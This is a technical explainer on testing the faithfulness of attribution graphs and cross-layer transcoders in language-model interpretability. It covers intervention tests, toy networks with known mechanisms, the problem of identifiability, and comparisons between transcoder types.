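A swap can fail because the intervention is too strong, even when the labels are right. Birardi and Paulo normally amplified the new features by a factor of 20, but when they searched for better settings, the successful factors were mostly around 2.4 or 6.9. Reducing the factor from 20 to 5 fixed 37 of 42 failed swaps involving Oklahoma. At a factor of 200, a single token from the amplified features typically took over the output.

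### Choosing the best setting afterwards

Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find where a feature acts, but it makes a successful test less convincing. Suppose an irrelevant feature has a 5% chance of producing the expected result at any one setting. With 20 independent settings, the chance of at least one success is 64%.

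Birardi and Paulo's results show how much such choices can matter. For the questions about state capitals, they reported success rates under several rules:

| Rule for choosing the intervention | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| City, state and capital features together, at a fixed strength | 31.5% |
| State and capital features only, at the same strength | 43.6% |
| The best of seven combinations for each swap | 69.8% |
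| The best combination, plus a search for a better strength | 72.8% |

Most of the increase came from choosing the combination separately for each swap, so 72.8% overstates the success rate to expect from a prediction made in advance. The labelled features still clearly matter. Random features succeeded in only 0.2% of swaps at the fixed strength, and a similar search over strengths and three random sets barely improved on that.

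The test also has to predict a specific result. In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, although they rarely produced the intended new one. Almost any large disturbance can make a model less confident, so a fall in the probability of "Austin" is weak evidence for a path, while a switch to the intended capital is much stronger evidence.

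A layer sweep can also test the graph. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act on "DAG" mostly through groups in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and to shrink as the patching range extended towards the last layer, because constrained patching would stop those groups from passing on the change. The shape of the whole curve can show that the graph is wrong, which makes it a much stronger test than the curve's highest point alone.

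### Compensation and changing attention

Removing a path may have little effect even if the path contributed to the answer in the original run, because other features or attention heads may compensate. For example, if "Texas" normally contributes 4 to the "Austin" logit, but another route adds 3 when "Texas" is missing, removing "Texas" lowers the logit by only 1. That drop accurately measures how much the model depends on "Texas", but it greatly understates how much "Texas" contributed in the original run.

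Researchers can look for compensation by checking which components become more active after the change. If they hold these components at their recorded values and the missing effect appears, the path was probably real.

Freezing attention can make a feature's measured effect either larger or smaller. It prevents heads from compensating for the feature's removal by attending to other tokens, but it can also hide part of the effect. If attention could change, removing the "Dallas" features might make later heads attend less to the city's name, so even less information about Texas would reach the answer.

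Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention in their interventions to match the graph. Birardi and Paulo let it change, and consider their successes stronger evidence for that reason. They suggest the mismatch with the graph may explain some of their failures. Running an experiment both ways would show how much of a feature's effect depends on changes in attention.

### What earlier circuit research found

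Researchers had similar problems before attribution graphs. In 2024, most circuits consisted of attention heads and MLPs, and a common test was to disable everything outside the circuit and measure how well the model still performed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined how much that measurement depended on how researchers disabled the other components.

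The main example was a circuit in GPT-2 for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the correct name, in this case "Mary". The full model favored the correct name over the other by some margin, and the score was the share of that margin that remained when only the circuit was working. The circuit's discoverers had reported a score of 87%.

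Miller and colleagues found that the score rose substantially when they disabled connections between components instead of whole components. One version gave a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average over many prompts, and when they stopped distinguishing between token positions.

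The scores also varied greatly between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. An average close to 100% can therefore combine prompts where the circuit does far too much with others where it does too little.

Part of the problem is that different ways of disabling a component remove different information. Miller and colleagues describe a small transformer with a known algorithm, in which one connection supplies only token positions. Replacing the connection's activity with its activity on another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts. Setting it to zero removes the positions and breaks the algorithm. So whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether tracking positions is part of the task.

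Setting a "Texas" feature to zero may remove the information that the place is a US state, as well as which state it is. Replacing its value with an average over many states would keep what the states have in common. If only setting it to zero affects the answer, the feature may be helping the model recognise the kind of place without identifying Texas.

### Controls, predictions and new prompts

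In a September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues found no separate faithfulness audits of CLTs or attribution graphs comparable to those of sparse autoencoders, but several studies have tested parts of the problem.

Researchers can test whether an effect depends on the particular features they chose by also changing random features from the same layers. Mao and colleagues made this comparison, with 95% confidence intervals, for features that recurred across many prompts. They traced only cases that the model got right, so their circuits can't show where its computation goes wrong.

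Birardi and Paulo used a stricter control on the Dallas graph. They kept the manually selected features but shuffled their group labels. The interventions had usually produced "Austin" with the correct labels, but never did with shuffled ones. This is good evidence that the labels contained useful information beyond the choice of features.

An intervention's effect is hard to predict before trying it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two CLT features that both seem to represent green. They fire on similar texts and promote similar tokens. When a model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

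The ineffective feature had strong connections to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes used in web design, so the researchers expected it to matter on a question about such codes. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The feature's connections had given them a falsifiable prediction about a new prompt.

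The researchers then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to change the answer. On a scale where 0 means that the right feature came first and 0.5 is chance, the average was 0.457 when Opus saw only texts that activated the features, and 0.355 when it also saw the tokens they promoted and their connections to later features. The result, which the researchers present as preliminary, suggests that the usual way of labelling features is a poor guide to what they cause, and that connections help only modestly.

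A path should also stay largely the same when the wording changes slightly. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this for models that rate text, using circuits without transcoders. In one case, of all the edges found in either the original circuit or the one traced after rewording the instructions, 74.9% were in both. Rewording changed the circuit no more than using different examples did, since circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65–70% of their edges. Chance would give less than 5%.

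*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* found a stable core in transcoder graphs, surrounded by parts that varied. Across 100 prompts for each concept, the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6–21 times as often as random features, so the core is less likely to be an accident of one prompt. But all the graphs for a model use the same transcoder, so an artefact of the transcoder could recur just as reliably.

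Testing a feature on similar prompts can also show that its label is too broad. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire graphed how GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should end in a later year. One influential feature seemed to compare numbers, but when Goodfire varied the starting year, the feature contributed only for years from 1706 to 1714. Intervening only on the original prompt could have made it look like part of a general rule.

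### A test that a path could fail

Suppose a researcher claims that a model gets from Dallas to Austin mainly through Texas. The following procedure would give the claim a fair chance to fail:

1. **Make the prediction first.** Choose the features in each group, and write down how far "say Austin" should fall, which answer should replace "Austin", and what result would count against the claim.
2. **Choose the settings on separate prompts.** Use a few cities to select $L$ and $M$, then keep the same settings for all the others. End the range before the layer where the "Texas" features read, so that the model's own MLPs have to produce the later effects.
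3. **Measure the knock-on effect.** Suppress the city features and subtract the effect expected from their direct edge to "say Austin". The remainder is the evidence for a chain.
4. **Test the intermediate step.** Suppress the city features again while holding the "Texas" features at their recorded values. If most of the effect passes through "Texas", the answer should largely recover. Then replace "Texas" with another state at its normal strength and check for that state's capital.
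5. **Vary the method.** Compare setting the features to zero with replacing them by an average over other states, and repeat both with attention frozen and free. Report all the results, including those that disagree.
6. **Use demanding controls.** Try random active features from the same layers, features with similar total influence, and the original features with shuffled labels. Search as many settings for the controls as for the real groups.
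7. **Test new cities and wordings.** Report the result for each prompt as well as the average, so that a few large successes can't hide many failures.

The claim would be doubtful if "say Austin" fell no further than expected from the direct edge, if restoring "Texas" did not bring back the answer, or if the controls worked equally well. If suppressing the city had almost no effect, the researcher should first look for components that became more active, since they may be compensating, and repeat the test with those held fixed. If there was still no effect, compensation would no longer be a good explanation, and the simplest conclusion would be that the model doesn't use the path.

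## Toy models whose true mechanism is known

Intervening on a language model can provide evidence against a proposed causal path, but there is no known correct graph to compare the finished graph with. Researchers do know the true mechanism of small networks whose weights or rules they chose themselves. If such a network calculates its answer but the transcoder uses a lookup table, the table must be an artifact of the transcoder.

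### A feature for a single data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note with preliminary results, used a network that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, so that 0.4 stays 0.4 and −0.7 becomes 0.7. Two ReLU neurons are enough for each number $x_i$:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i) .$$

In the training data, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the right features, one for each ReLU in the formula.

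Olah then changed the data but not the network. A single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, now appeared over and over. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that adds the following to the output:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(g\; p \cdot x - b) .$$

Training sets the numbers $g$ and $b$. Suppose $g$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. On the repeated input, $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the ReLU gives 1 and the feature writes $p$, the correct output. On an input whose only non-zero number is 0.9, the ReLU receives −1.1 and the feature stays off.

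Olah calls the transcoder's feature for $p$ a datapoint feature. It is a lookup-table feature, like those in the addition graph. But the network applies the same rule to every number, including $p$, so the transcoder memorised something that the network did not.

A datapoint feature isn't always a mistake. Language models probably do memorise some passages, and a good transcoder should then have features for them.

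### Why repetition and sparsity work together

On $p$, the true rule needs three active features, while the datapoint feature can produce the output by itself. Olah's sparsity penalty uses a tanh, like the one for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), so it roughly counts active features. Using the datapoint feature lowers the penalty by about 2 whenever $p$ appears. If $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data and the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the average weighted penalty per training example falls by about $2\lambda r$.

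Against this saving, the transcoder has to make room for the new feature. If the three ordinary features still fired on $p$, each output would be 2 instead of 1. Olah found that they had rotated so as to stay off on the repeated input. For instance, the feature for the first number might come to read

$$x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3 .$$

This equals $x_1$ when the other two numbers are zero, and it equals 0 on $p$. But on the input (0.8, 0.6, 0, …) it gives 0.5, which is too low. Memorising $p$ is worthwhile only if the benefit outweighs errors like this one.

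This fits what Olah found by varying both settings. Whether datapoint features formed depended on the product of repetition and sparsity pressure. A special feature for a datapoint brings almost no benefit unless the datapoint is repeated, and activating one feature instead of three has no advantage without a sparsity penalty.

In the same invented example, the memorised answer is wrong for the input (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0, …). The three rotated features give 0 and the datapoint feature gives 0.4, so the transcoder returns 0.4 for each of the first three numbers, while the network returns 0.8. The average error can stay low if such inputs are rare in training.

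To measure memorisation, Olah checks whether a feature explains $p$ as a whole better than it explains any one of the three numbers. For a feature $f$ that writes the vector $y_f(p)$ on the repeated input, the score is

$$m(f,p) = \text{ReLU}\!\left(y_f(p)\cdot \hat{p} \;-\; \max_{j}\, y_f(p)\cdot e_j\right),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is $p$ scaled to length 1 and $e_j$ is the direction of the $j$-th number, for the first three numbers. A datapoint feature that writes (1, 1, 1) scores $\sqrt{3} - 1$, or about 0.73. An ordinary feature that writes (1, 0, 0) gets $1/\sqrt{3} - 1$ inside the brackets, which is negative, so its score is 0. The transcoder's total memorisation is the sum over its features. Olah calls the measure crude, and it works only because the repeated point is known in advance.

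### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The datapoint feature gives the right output on $p$ for the wrong reason, and a small change to the input exposes it. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the network lowers only the first output. The datapoint feature lowers all three by 0.1. In terms of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes, the first three numbers have these entries at $p$:

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{datapoint}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

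Olah therefore added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the two Jacobians:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2 .$$

The subscript $F$ means squaring every entry of the difference and adding up the squares. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6.

Calculating the whole matrix for every training example would be extremely expensive in a large model. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and compares the results, which takes little computation:

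$$\mathbb{E}_v\; K\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \rVert_2^2 .$$

The constant $K$ depends on how one draws $v$, and is 1 if each entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The example then has eight possible vectors. The two whose entries are all the same give 12, and the other six give 4. The average is $(2 \times 12 + 6 \times 4)/8 = 6$, the same as the full calculation.

With this term in the loss, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly rotated.

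One of Olah's two reasons for caution about using the method on real models is that a transcoder could exploit a penalty based on total activity. It could correct the Jacobian with features that have steep slopes but small outputs, which add little to the penalty. For example, a feature that computes $\text{ReLU}(10x - 9.9)$ outputs only 0.1 when $x$ is 1, but its slope there is 10. A penalty closer to a count of active features would discourage this, and a further term could penalise each feature's contribution to the slopes.

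The other reason is superposition. Suppose a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When the feature is active, the Jacobian should have one large component for it and nine small ones that come from the neurons' other uses. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would have to reproduce those nine too, although they are unrelated to what the model is computing on that input. Olah therefore wants transcoders to match the Jacobian more closely, but not exactly.

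Real transcoders are far from either. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians in one layer of Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely follow a single MLP neuron. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues explain in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that part of the gap is built into transcoders. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes along at most 50 independent directions, even if the MLP responds to more. In their tests on the 18-layer model from the circuit-tracing work, larger transcoders seemed to match the MLP less well.

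### Language models with known neurons

Absolute values are much simpler than language, and Olah deliberately made $p$ unusually common. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a more realistic test by training a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute at any token. Each MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, the kind of structure transcoders are supposed to find.

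The researchers trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one of these MLPs, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. They then matched each neuron to the learned feature with the most similar output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also did better when both methods had the wrong number of active features, with 0.661 against 0.378 when that number was four.

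So learning to imitate the MLP reveals more of its real units than learning to rebuild its output. Still, the cosine similarity was only 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees, even though the transcoder had the right number of features and the right rule for choosing them. Researchers who study an ordinary language model don't know the right number or the right rule.

Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to watch polysemantic neurons form. They trained an MLP with only 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate the original 8,192-neuron MLP. Each original neuron was associated mainly with about 20 neurons in the smaller network, but each of those drew on about 150 original neurons. One neuron in the smaller network combined body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time, among other things.

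Shabalin and Piotrowski did a similar experiment with an MLP from Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons. They trained networks of the same design to reproduce its output. A network of equal width learned close copies of 72.6% of the original neurons. With each halving of the width, the share fell, first to 28.2%, then to 6.3% and then to 0.9%. Yet the narrowest network left only 15.2% of the variance in the output unexplained, compared with 2.3% for the widest.

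The narrowest network had almost none of the original units but still predicted most of their output. For example, one original neuron fires on an opening bracket before an aside. A network with a quarter of the original width had no copy of this neuron, but its neurons for dashes, commas and digits together pushed the output in roughly the right direction. A path traced through the dash neuron would accurately describe the smaller network but reveal little about the original. Like transcoders, these networks learned by comparing their outputs with the original's, but they were not transcoders because nothing forced them to keep few neurons active.

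### A two-step network

All these experiments study one layer at a time. Olah points out that a transcoder can't stray arbitrarily far from the model if it has to predict each layer's output in a single step. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have the same contents in memory after every operation are probably the same program. This requirement only partly applies to a CLT, because a feature that reads at one layer can also supply the outputs of later layers.

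*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows what can follow. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d) .$$

Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

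$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If $a$ and $b$ are the same, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which fires only if both pairs differ:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1) .$$

Here are one true case and one false case:

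| Inputs $a, b, c, d$ | $e$ | $f$ | $g$ | $h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, $e$ and $h$ add up to 2, and subtracting 1 leaves 1. In the second, only $e$ is active, so the final neuron receives 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 32 features per layer and a per-layer transcoder (PLT) on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced each layer's outputs perfectly. The PLT kept the computation's two steps. Its second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and fired only when the whole expression was true.

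With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT used no second-layer features. Its eight active first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four each activated for one of the four input combinations that make the expression true. The other four each activated for a case in which one of the XORs is false, and set the matching intermediate values to zero.

A feature for the combination in the table's first row could, for example, compute

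$$q = \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) .$$

This gives 1 on that combination. Flipping the sign of any input lowers the sum by 2 and switches the feature off. When it is on, the feature can write $e$ and $h$ to the first layer's output and $i$ to the second's together.

In a graph from the PLT, the inputs lead to the XOR results, which lead to the answer. In a graph from the CLT, the inputs lead directly to both the XOR results and the answer. The XOR results still appear in what the features write, but they have no effect on the answer. Someone who had only the second graph would conclude that the network had memorised the four true cases.

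We can test which graph is right by setting $h$ to 0 between the layers in the case where the answer is true. The final neuron then receives $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, and the answer changes to false. The CLT still predicts true, because its features have already read the inputs and written the answer.

The same intervention helps distinguish a skipped step from the repetition that CLTs are meant to simplify. If two layers only add to the same direction, breaking the connection between them should barely change the behaviour. Here the second layer reads the directions the first layer writes to and computes something new from them, so breaking the connection stops the model from producing the right answer.

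### Why the shortcut is cheap

A sufficiently wide shallow network can imitate a deep one, and a CLT is very wide. The extra features this shortcut requires add to the sparsity penalty only on inputs where they are active. A lookup table can therefore have thousands of entries and be penalized for only one or two at a time.

The penalty also charges little for writing to several layers. If a feature has $n$ decoder vectors of length 1, joining them end to end gives a vector of length

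$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{n} .$$

A feature that writes to two layers has a penalty of about 1.41, while two separate features have a total penalty of 2. With four layers, the penalty is 2 for a single feature and 4 for separate features.

The tanh makes the difference larger because it levels off. If its input for one decoder vector is 1, four separate features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of $4 \times \tanh(1) \approx 3.05$, while one feature that writes to all four layers has a penalty of $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$. Some CLTs have no such penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active features, so extra decoder vectors are not penalized.

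Nothing in the loss favours the true intermediate steps, so training should produce the shortcut if it reconstructs the outputs equally well with fewer active features.

### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to add up the lengths of the decoder vectors, instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result, so that four vectors of length 1 incur a penalty of 4. The researchers considered this the most promising change but had not tried it when they first described the problem. Hansen, who trained CLTs for the Qwen 3 models, tried it and reported in an online comment that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. It also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the tanh harder to tune. Hansen suggested a separate penalty on decoder length might help.

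The tanh may be one reason for the disappointing result. If the sum stays inside the tanh, the feature that writes to four layers has a penalty of $\tanh(4) \approx 1.00$ instead of 0.96, still far below 3.05. Hansen's experiment was also informal, and it measured where features were active, not whether the CLT had skipped any steps.

Another proposal is to limit how far a feature can write, e.g. to the next five layers. This would also reduce the compute needed for training, since an 80-layer CLT would need decoders for about 400 pairs of layers instead of 3,240. A feature could no longer jump from the start of a model to the end, but the CLT could still skip any step that fits within five layers. In the XOR network, only a limit of one layer would help, and that would turn the CLT into a PLT.

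The researchers also suggested penalising uneven activity across layers, though this could make the CLT learn spurious features for layers that do very little. A more ambitious idea is to reward features for following the activity of the model's own neurons.

Jacobian matching, applied to each layer separately, would also detect the skipped step. In the true case, the network's final neuron has a slope of 1 with respect to each of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. A CLT with no second-layer features has slopes of 0, which adds 4 to the penalty. But the penalty would also apply when a CLT feature stands in for several layers that amplify the same information, so it could remove much of the reason for using a CLT.

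### Does a skipped step matter if the answers agree?

Some readers doubted that the XOR result was a failure, because a single MLP layer could compute the whole expression, so a one-layer account might be correct for every input. The researchers replied that people use a CLT to learn how the original network solved the task, not to predict its output, and this network solved it in two steps.

Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The example features fail this test. With inputs 2, −1, 1, 1, the network's $e$ is 2 and its final neuron gives 1, but the feature $q$ and its three counterparts for the other true cases all give 0. A PLT that had learned the network's own formulas would predict this correctly.

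The researchers accepted that this would be a useful test, but not that it defines faithfulness. Two programs can multiply any pair of whole numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Comparing their outputs would not reveal that they work differently.

Interventions narrow this disagreement because the two multiplication programs have different intermediate results, and changing one of those results can have different consequences, as with the shop assistant's tax rate. The CLT's account of the XOR network is good enough for predicting answers on ordinary inputs, but it is wrong, even on the 16 training inputs, if the goal is to change an intermediate step or to know whether the model took it.

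The small number of inputs is a more serious objection. The CLT had 32 features per layer and needed entries for only a handful of cases. With 20 independent true-or-false inputs, a complete table would need over a million entries, too many for most dictionaries. The loss would still favor fewer active features, but the CLT might have to represent the intermediate steps. Language falls in between, since most sentences are new but many phrases are common enough to be worth an entry. The toy network shows that the loss can reward skipping a step, but the researchers report only preliminary signs that this happens in real language models.

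### Is there only one right explanation?

The researchers could tell which account of the XOR network was right because they had written its weights. A trained network has no known mechanism to check an account against, and several accounts may fit it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls this a problem of identifiability, a term from statistics for whether the data determine a single answer.

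Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched for every explanation that met the usual standards. In one search, they found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity, and found an average of about 536 per circuit.

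A single neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.25 as "on", and AND if we count only activations above 0.75. We can build XOR from such gates in several ways, for instance as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$".

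Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms. They looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate values, even when the researchers replaced those values with ones from other inputs. This test is demanding and similar to swapping "Texas" for "California", but 159 assignments of neurons to intermediate values passed it perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

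As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to about 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment in the second.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of valid circuits, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models do many things at once, so they might allow fewer rival explanations than these networks. But the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

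These counts need care because a circuit passed the first search if it gave the right answers by itself, whether or not the full network relied on it. Many of the explanations also describe the same algorithm in different neurons, which matters less if the goal is only to know the steps. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since one extra node is a weak reason to reject an otherwise good explanation.

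They also consider whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and an explanation of a network might likewise be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. To tell whether a network looks up an answer or calculates it, the explanations that pass the tests need to agree only on whether an intermediate step exists. If they all include Texas between Dallas and Austin, it doesn't matter much that they place it in different neurons. But if some go straight from Dallas to Austin, the question remains open.

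## Comparing different decompositions of the same model

Researchers could check the XOR network's graph against a known mechanism. They can't do this for a large language model, but they can trace the same prediction using different decompositions of the model. If a step appears with only one kind of transcoder, it may be an artifact of that transcoder, but it is more likely to be real if it also appears in the model's own neurons.

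Agreement between two transcoders is weaker evidence because both are trained to reproduce the same outputs with few active features, and so can have the same errors.

### Shorter paths and higher scores

Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on their 18-layer model, using 10 million features in each case. One of their measures was the length of the paths from the prompt's tokens to the output, weighted by influence. If we add the "Dallas" token to the small Dallas graph, the shortcut has two edges and a share of 0.2, while the route through "Texas" has three edges and a share of 0.6. The average length is

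$$\frac{2 \times 0.2 + 3 \times 0.6}{0.8} = 2.75 .$$

Paths that start at an error node don't count.

The average was 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures beside two graphs of a single prompt, an analogy about capital cities, so they probably describe only that prompt. The replacement scores, 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the PLTs, also appear beside graphs of one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via". The averages over many prompts appear only in plots, but they also favor the CLT. Moving from PLTs to a CLT improved the graphs' scores more than any other change.

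The completeness scores for the "Examiner interviews" graphs are almost equal, at 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the PLTs. Path length could explain why the replacement scores differ so much more. If every step keeps 80% of the influence, a path of 2.3 steps keeps $0.80^{2.3}$, or about 0.60. If every step keeps 78%, a path of 3.7 steps keeps about 0.40. This check is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that the CLT explains each step about as well as the PLTs do. The CLT would then have a higher replacement score mainly because its paths have fewer steps, which is an improvement only if the missing steps were redundant.

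Other groups have found a smaller gap. In the joint review that Lindsey and colleagues introduce, CLTs generally got higher replacement scores than PLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with the same number of parameters, but the PLTs were not dramatically worse. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 on the same two models.

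A replacement model that imitates the original more closely also doesn't always get a higher replacement score. The review describes an attempt to fine-tune PLTs so that the replacement model's predictions would match the original's. The KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another (0 when they are identical), fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

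### Cross-layer superposition

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph has a path of length seven that consists entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph replaces them all with features in layer 1.

This repetition is useful because the residual stream in many models, including the 18-layer one, grows exponentially from layer to layer, so normalisation makes old information weaker and weaker. Suppose the information "Copenhagen" has a strength of 10 when the stream's size is 100, which gives it a strength of 0.1 after normalisation. If the stream grows to 400 and nothing boosts "Copenhagen", that falls to 0.025. Later layers have to raise its strength before normalisation to 40 to keep it at 0.1 afterwards.

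In cross-layer superposition, several successive layers compute one feature together, as if they were a single large MLP. Representing their combined work with one CLT feature makes the graph shorter and more robust. If a PLT fails to learn one of the seven Copenhagen features, the path breaks there and can't be traced back to the prompt.

A genuine sequence of steps is different, because a later layer turns the earlier result into something new, as when a model gets from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers who built the XOR network suggest comparing directions. If one layer writes in a direction largely perpendicular to the later layer's output, it has computed a separate intermediate result. One can also hide the earlier layer's output from the later layer, much as in the test on the XOR network:

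| Arrangement | What the later layer reads | Effect of hiding the earlier output |
|---|---|---|
| Layers contribute in parallel | the original input | the later contribution stays the same |
| Later layer amplifies | a weaker version of the same feature | the feature becomes weaker |
| Sequence of steps | an intermediate result | the final result is lost |

The Copenhagen prompt seems to involve more than amplification. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in a chain. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the model also works the way the PLT graph shows, the CLT graph is unfaithful.

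### The software licence

The MIT licence, a standard text for sharing software, lets people "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma-2-2B has memorised it and predicts "sell" after "and/or" with nearly 100% probability. The XOR network paper traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder and got two different explanations.

The PLT graph has two important groups of features in the late layers. One promotes any form of the word "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "sell". Because both groups promote "sell", it becomes the top prediction.

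The verb features get input from the verbs in the list and from features for software and legal text. The features for forms of "sell" depend on a larger circuit that detects "and/or" and, separately, the context of a software licence. They also have direct edges from particular words in the licence, and these edges may be the memorised part. On this interpretation, the model applies its general grammar as usual, and memorisation only corrects the result.

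The CLT graph also has a feature for forms of "sell", and another that fires on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But both features connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify a single token or fire on almost everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features. Anyone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model looks up the next word from the memorised text.

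To test whether the verb features were specific to the licence, the researchers used a language model to write 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features fired in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of those without. Steering the features at −0.7 times their normal activity on the real licence made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell".

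They then wrote a made-up licence that also contained a list of present-tense verbs. The same features were active, and steering them changed the form of the predicted verbs again, to words such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing". So these features affect Gemma's predictions in new text as well as memorised text, which is hard to explain if they are part of a lookup table for one licence.

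However, the steering doesn't show that grammar chose "sell" on the real licence. A memorised answer must also favour "sell" over "selling", so steering against that preference could produce "selling" whether the preference came from grammar or memory. A better test would suppress the earlier features that recognise a list of present-tense verbs, leave the licence features alone, and check whether the form of the answer changes. If it didn't, that would support the lookup account.

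The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right. Gemma may use a shallow lookup table here, and the intermediate steps may be artefacts of the PLTs. They had also noticed that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, but could not explain why, so the licence may be an especially hard case for the CLT.

### A shift towards early layers

The licence example could be an isolated case, so the researchers also looked for signs that CLTs skip steps more generally. They trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while in the PLTs the number was similar across layers.

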